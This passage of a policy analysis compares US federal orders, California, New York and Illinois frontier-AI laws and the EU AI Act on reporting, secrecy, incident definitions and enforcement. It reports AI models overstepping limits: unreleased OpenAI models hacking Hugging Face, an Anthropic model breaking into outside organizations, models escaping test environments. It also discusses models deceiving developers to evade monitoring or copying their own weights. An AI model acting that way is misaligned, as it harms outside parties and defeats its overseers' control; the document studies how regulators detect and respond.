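All of this is formally voluntary. The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a company that never contacts the government does not violate it. It also does not require companies to report their training plans, clusters or custody of weights, which Biden's order did. A model could automate much of AI research without becoming a covered frontier model, although a model that good at programming would probably also be good at hacking.

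The order is public, so anyone can find out who sets the threshold, but not what it is. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not for publishing them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not release it. The largest companies had read it. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), open-source developers had mostly not seen the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. Small developers will struggle to prepare for a review if only their larger competitors know its terms.

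The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Controls on access, and the Clayton task force

The administration had begun influencing releases before the framework existed. In June, more than a month before the agencies' deadline for designing the voluntary process, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan was for the government to approve access customer by customer.

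*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users themselves, through cybersecurity programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. These accounts could both be literally true, since approving customers is different from approving a release, but the difference is small for a company that can sell a model only to customers the government has accepted.

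On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees what public companies must tell investors. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

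*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It started a 120-day clock, which runs out in February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents, including rogue behavior by their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies that need the administration's goodwill to release their products have good reason to comply, even though the warning is not a statute that defines an incident and sets a deadline and a fine.

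The government's own testers have become less visible. Officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders could have compared that research with the companies' own claims.

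### Whether reporting to the executive concentrates power

If only the president's officials learn what frontier models can do, the government is better informed, but those officials may also gain power over everyone who doesn't know. One of the two orders gives more reason for this worry than the other.

Biden's order gave the government more information but, as far as outsiders can tell, little control. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. The secrecy of the reports made the system easy to abolish, because hardly anyone outside the government had seen one and could say what the country lost when the reporting stopped. Under the Defense Production Act, only the president could release companies' answers, and only by finding that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. An administration embarrassed by what it had learned would have had little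 reason to make that finding.

Under Trump, companies had fewer formal duties to report, yet the administration exerted far more control over who could use their models. Reporting to the executive therefore can't fully explain that control. The administration could also use export restrictions and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with it, and it applied unpublished criteria case by case. Early access adds to that power because officials can object before a model has customers who would miss it.

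Officials could also abuse their power to choose trusted partners. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model early can fix flaws in its own systems, and perhaps improve its products, before its competitors do. The order's stated reason for early access is security, and officials may well be choosing partners on that basis. But if they favored a political ally, the excluded companies and Congress could not easily show it without the selection criteria and a list of applicants.

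The reasons for confidentiality are still substantial. A list of clusters with their locations and physical defenses would be useful to a spy or saboteur. Publishing hacking benchmarks could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers, which would ruin the tests. A company's training plans for the next six months are valuable trade secrets. Companies may also describe a failed test more frankly if the description won't soon appear in a newspaper or lawsuit. This matters even when a law compels them to answer, because a truthful answer can still leave out what an official would most want to know. Bills now in Congress would also keep some reports confidential.

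These reasons for secrecy apply much more to what companies report than to how the government uses it. Biden's order published its thresholds without revealing any trade secrets. The NSA might reasonably classify its exact test questions, and perhaps its threshold if publishing it would show adversaries which abilities the United States most fears. But the administration could publish the procedure for choosing partners, the number of models it has reviewed and the length of each delay, withholding company names for a few months if necessary. Congressional committees could see the rest in closed session. Voters would still not know how close any company was to AGI, but they would know how often officials had intervened and could ask them why.

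## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While federal policy moved from confidential surveys to voluntary testing, three states passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish some information and report other information to state agencies. California passed the first, SB 53. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53, a much narrower bill, on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording and take effect on January 1, 2027.

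These laws concern catastrophic risk, so a company has to disclose progress only when it bears on that risk. None of them mentions AGI or requires a company to report how fast its models are improving.

### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

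Developers below the revenue line have few duties. They must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a report with seven items, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company, but no test results are required. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments or report on internal use, and only they can be fined. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product could therefore train a model close to AGI without having to tell the public anything until it released the model.

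A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

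### What large developers publish

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds if one does. The framework must also cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it must follow its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

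The company must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps the company took under its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough, so SB 53 mainly made an existing practice mandatory for companies that already published good system cards.

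The statute's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company therefore has to publish its transparency report when it gives a new model to even a few chosen customers. This could matter for the trusted partners who get early access under Trump's 2026 order. Letting its own staff use a model doesn't count as deployment, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house.

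Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### The confidential summaries of internal use

A subsection of California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring progress reports. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must approve any other schedule, while in California the developer only has to tell OES about it.

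The word "any" makes this duty depend on the company's framework. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they assess internal use and then to follow that description, but it does not directly order assessments at set times. A company that promised a review before every major internal rollout might have something to summarize each quarter, while one that promised a single annual review could truthfully send very little between reviews.

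The hypothetical company discussed earlier, whose model could complete a month-long research project on March 3, released that model on September 15. Suppose it files its summaries at the end of each quarter. If it has assessed the model by March 31, OES learns about the risk four weeks after the capability appeared. If it finishes the assessment in April, OES may learn nothing until June 30, 17 weeks after the capability appeared. Either way, the public waits until September to find out, whereas under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule it would have known by March 17. The summary might also omit how much of the company's research the model now does, even if it covers whether the model could evade control.

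An earlier version of the bill would have required more public disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes legislators made to narrow the bill and address opponents' concerns. One change replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to OES. The latest amendments were printed less than a week before the committee's hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill 18 days after the hearing.

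The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model escaped monitoring, but not the whole summary. SB 53 already lets companies redact sensitive details from what they publish, and legislators could have applied the same rule here. Companies could still object that even a heavily redacted summary would reveal to rivals that an unreleased model exists, but the existence of such models is also what the public most needs to learn from these summaries.

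The statute does little to ensure that anyone uses the summaries. OES must review companies' incident reports, but it is not required to review their summaries of internal use. It must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, OES must also produce an annual report, which only needs to cover incidents.

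Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company at the new threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Fines could influence a company of that size only if the attorney general found many violations or got wide publicity for one.

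### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the resulting amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier text with one that closely follows SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the law's independent audits as the main way it goes further than the other two laws.

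All three laws use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The main differences are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| **Agency** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
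| **Registration** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| **Annual audits** | None | None | From 2028 |
| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
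| **First state report on incidents** | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has registered. It gives its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and pays a share of the agency's costs. The states learn little about AI progress from this. But the agencies will publish lists of registered developers, so outsiders will know which companies accept that the laws apply to them. California publishes no such list under SB 53.

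New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer. This is true of public models, but a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its San Francisco office has no users in New York, so New York may never receive a summary about it. California's law matters most for internal models because several of the leading companies work there.

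Unlike OES, the New York office can write rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act gives modest examples, such as information about what happened after an incident. Still, the office could try to require dated capability scores for internal models without new legislation, although a company might well sue, arguing that this went beyond an act about catastrophic risk.

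Of these laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring outside verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its framework and meeting its other disclosure duties, including the summaries of internal use. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

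The company still chooses the auditor and makes the redactions, and even the state gets a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and a company can fully comply with a weak one. But this is better than no audit, because an auditor would have a good chance of noticing if, for example, a company had skipped an assessment of its best internal model.

### Testing the compute threshold

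Consider a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is less than half of the legal threshold, so the original training run alone would not bring the model under any of the three laws, regardless of its capabilities.

The laws also count compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model. If the developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original run, the total would rise to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. A further upgrade using 10^25 operations would raise the total to 1.06 × 10^26, making the upgraded model a frontier model. A company that keeps building on one model therefore can't avoid the laws indefinitely by splitting the training into small steps.

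Other uses of compute are harder to classify. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or run thousands of experiments to find a better method before the final training run. The statutes mention neither use. On a narrow reading, the smaller model could gain much of the larger one's ability without the larger model's compute counting toward the threshold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 below the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If his totals include everything the laws count, those models are not legally frontier models, and Anthropic would owe no transparency reports, incident reports or summaries of internal use for them. Anthropic would still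 be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its framework would have to cover only the models above it. Leading companies do publish system cards for smaller models, but these laws don't require them to continue.

Lawmakers may also overestimate how many models the threshold will cover over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' compute, the projections are probably too high.

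During the debate over SB 1047, critics warned that a fixed threshold might capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must favor definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, since companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Test scores are generally easier for outsiders to verify but harder for a company to predict before training.

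The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can enact them. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. They also covered some foundation models below the compute threshold. Restoring that coverage for companies that qualify as large frontier developers would close most of the gap. These companies already have safety staff and a framework, so the extra cost would be small.

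### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models compromised outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi called the scale and sophistication of the incident "shocking even by AI safety-research standards". Of the three states' laws, only California's was in force at the time, and it probably required a report only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

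SB 53 requires a report only if the model used more than 10^26 operations and the event was a critical safety incident. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
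- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

Reports of the July event describe compromised systems but no injuries. That appears to rule out the model-weights and loss-of-control categories, even if OpenAI temporarily lost control of its models.

The category for catastrophic risk is less clear. The statute defines such a risk by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the most natural reading is that harm on that scale has to occur. But the statute also lists kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and an aggressive prosecutor could argue that smaller harm is enough if the model's conduct carried a serious risk of much larger harm. A company that hadn't read the law that way would have a reasonable defense.

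The deception category is the most promising basis for requiring a report because it requires no harm. But a report would have been due only if the models had misled OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems, not merely because they broke into another organization's system. The exception for tests would not automatically have excused the company, because a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to elicit deception. Even if the models had deceived OpenAI, the company would have been the first to judge whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

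New York and Illinois use the same four incident categories as California, so they would treat a similar event in 2027 the same way. Their 72-hour deadline will speed up only reports that the definition already requires. California legislators knew they were narrowing the definition, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a change that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The change spared companies from reporting every alarming test, but it also removed much of the early warning the law could have provided.

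CalMatters (2025) reported that California will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but not with people who make public records requests. The legislators' copies may also have redactions. The reports can be brief, since the state's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. An official who wanted to know months later what a model had done might find that the company had deleted the logs.

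Newsom responded to the year's incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office published recommendations. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and called for broader incident reporting. If OES's first annual report counts few of those incidents, the narrow definition will be one likely reason.

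### What employees can report

SB 53 gives its main whistleblower protections to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

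If a covered employee sues and shows that they were punished partly for reporting, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This high standard of proof gives safety staff substantial protection.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do much less for the people who know most about progress. A researcher who trains models might notice that the models now do most of the team's work and worry that nobody can check the results, but this researcher probably isn't a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects someone who reports a violation of the law, but building a dangerous model in secret does not in itself violate SB 53. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was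 eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is a fair description of the protections for contractors and most researchers, though it is too strong for what safety staff received.

The whistleblower section of SB 53 is broader than the rest of the law in that it covers dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A safety employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a model that the company itself didn't have to report on.

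Illinois offers similar protections and adds its own agency to the list of those who can receive reports. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect employees who report violations of SB 315 in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and does not provide for government audits. Ball had considered whistleblower protections essential to a scheme without such audits. None of these laws protects employees who go to the press, so the public still depends on officials to act on reports and decide what to reveal.

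### Whether agencies can use what they receive

Even complete reports would do little good if nobody at OES could understand them. The agency is best known for coordinating the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It receives AI reports through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A cybersecurity team could probably understand a report on stolen weights, but it is less clear that it could judge whether a company's argument about a deceptive model was sound.

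New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the state's law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York and Illinois can both charge large developers for the cost of running their programs, while California's SB 53 includes no comparable fee.

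Hiring may be a bigger difficulty than money, because a state that wants people who can judge a frontier developer's safety claims has to compete for them with the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California on how to implement SB 53. One member of its writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI.

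Skilled staff would also need evidence to check companies' claims against. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports this objection, since it gives OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, inspect a model or send in an auditor. The attorney general might obtain a company's unredacted documents in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one.

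Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California took some steps in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. These laws may produce competent auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require a frontier developer to hire one.

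Nobody outside the state government can yet measure what the confidential reports have achieved. OES's public portal does not list how many incident reports or summaries OES has received, and the first aggregated incident figures are not due until January 2027. Even those figures will not show how many summaries of internal use arrived or whether anyone acted on them. Enforcement is also difficult to judge. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it could compare the company's published framework and system card. An outside group would have no documents to compare if a company broke its promises about a model it used only internally.

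Supporters can reply that the law was meant to be modest. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their safety methods, but it is less persuasive as a defense of SB 53's scope, because the fixed compute threshold and the narrow list of incidents, the parts that have aged worst, are themselves detailed rules.

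Reports can also influence a company even if officials barely read them. To file a summary, the company's staff have to agree on a written account of the risks from its internal models. The ban on materially false statements also covers nonpublic ones, so a misleading summary could lead to a fine. If an accident happened later, investigators could find out what the company had told the state and when. These effects are useful, but they mostly come after something has gone wrong.

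Sharing reports between states could help officials understand them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The three states' small teams could then compare what a company had told each of them, and one good specialist could help all three. New York's act makes this easier than California's because it expressly allows the office to pass summaries of internal use to other government bodies. But each copy would add some risk of a leak, and the public would see no more than before.

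California may soon require much more of companies. The recommendations that Newsom's office published in November would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and require transparency about automated AI research. In December, according to Newsweek, legislators introduced bills on several of these subjects, while a draft bill in Congress would block state laws on model development for three years. If California does get reports on automated research, OES or another agency will have to judge whether a company's AI systems are close to improving their successors without human help, although the people best able to judge this currently work for the companies.

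## The European Union's duty to notify before a model is finished

Unlike the three state laws, the European Union's AI Act requires a company to report that it is about to train a model, if the company plans to put the model on the EU market. The act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to developers anywhere in the world that supply models in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

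### Which models the duty covers

The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The original training run of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example fell short of the state threshold but was nearly five times the EU's.

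The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can adjust the threshold itself, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to legislators. These powers make it less likely that an efficient, highly capable model will escape the rules, but the Commission first has to learn that the model exists.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer some questions about counting compute that the state laws leave open. If a company has a model write 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to write all 100. It can leave out exploratory experiments that only taught its researchers something, and the original training of a large model that it distills into a smaller one. A company could therefore use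 a lot of compute to develop a better method or a large internal model and still report a modest figure for the model it sells. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 of the act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Since companies can calculate training compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use and notify the Commission if later training will take the model over the threshold.

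On March 3, the hypothetical company discussed earlier had a model that could complete a month-long research project, and it released the model on September 15. Suppose the company had decided the previous October 1 to train this model in a 90-day run starting on November 1. The model would have a trillion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, which requires 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that the company has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act.

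| Date | What the Commission receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| **October 15:** notice due | An estimate of training compute and the method behind it | Nothing |
| **November 8:** the run passes 10^25 operations | Nothing new | Nothing |
| **November 19:** last day to share the safety framework | The full framework, with forecasts of when the company will reach higher levels of risk | Perhaps a summary of the framework |
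| **March 3:** the model can complete the research project | Perhaps an updated framework, if the new ability has made the old one inadequate | Nothing |
| **September 15:** release | A detailed report on the model | A summary of that report, and the model itself |

The Commission would have received the EU notice in October. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would have produced a public notice five months later, on March 17, and a law triggered by release would have produced its first document 11 months after the EU notice. However, the EU notice would have disclosed only the size of the planned training run, while Ball and Kokotajlo's would have described what the model could do.

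The Commission gets notice early partly because the notice contains so little. The company gives its estimate of training compute to two significant figures, which can be off by up to 30%, and explains how it arrived at it. It does not have to describe the model's expected abilities or how much of the work AI systems are doing. A series of these notices would show how quickly companies were scaling up their training, but not how much ability they gained per operation.

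A company that disputes the classification has to reveal more. To show that its model is not among the most advanced, it should submit the benchmark results it has achieved or expects. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters. A frontier developer has no reason to dispute the classification, so its notice can omit all this information.

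### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

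The framework sorts risks into tiers and must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, a company whose best model is in the second tier for hacking would have to estimate when it will have a model in the third. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. None of the three state laws requires a forecast like this.

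These forecasts concern dangers, so a company need not predict when its models will be able to do an accountant's job. The AI Office could still learn a good deal from them about progress toward AGI, because every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. But each company defines its own tiers, so the AI Office can't directly compare dates from different companies.

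During training, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of compute or a stage of development. They complete a full risk assessment before release and send the AI Office a Model Report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this report describes the model, its risks and the company's safeguards. Signatories must update the report if something undermines its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They also review the framework at least once a year, or sooner after events such as a serious near miss.

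The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the Commission counts that as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, while California would require a report only if the event fit one of its narrower categories.

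The public sees much less than the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes published summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, but signatories have to publish these only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Notices, forecasts and incident reports go to the AI Office in confidence. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A company could argue that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. If that argument succeeded, the public would learn of the model only when the company released it.

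The European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still comply with the act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

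### Models used only inside a company

The act is weakest on models that a company never releases. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and models built and used solely for scientific research. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps its model in-house may never have to write one. The Commission would still have the original notice if the company had planned a release and then changed its mind, but a company that never planned a release could argue that it didn't owe a notice either.

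The exemption has limits. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every answer a public chatbot gives would probably qualify. A model that designs the company's next model is a harder case. The company could call this research, while the Commission could reply that the company can't supply its products without the system that builds them. The Commission seems to have the better argument if the model also maintains software that customers use every day, but the company does if it uses the model only for experiments. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling.

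The Code's requirements extend beyond the Model Report. A signatory's framework must take into account the models it is developing or using as well as those on the market, and continuous risk assessment starts with the main training run. A signatory that sells some models in the EU would therefore struggle to justify a framework that ignored its strongest internal system, but it could comply without giving the AI Office that system's test scores.

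### Enforcement in late 2026

Companies have had to comply with these duties since August 2, 2025, but they got until August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. In the meantime, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, shows no change to the notification duty, and the enforcement powers took effect on time.

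The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The possibility of a European fine could influence a company's decisions even if the Commission rarely imposed one.

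Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions, so the office evidently has a working list of them. Public accounts of the requests don't include the number of companies that have filed notices under Article 52 or the models those notices cover.

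The first real test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

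Formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It has announced no fine against either company.

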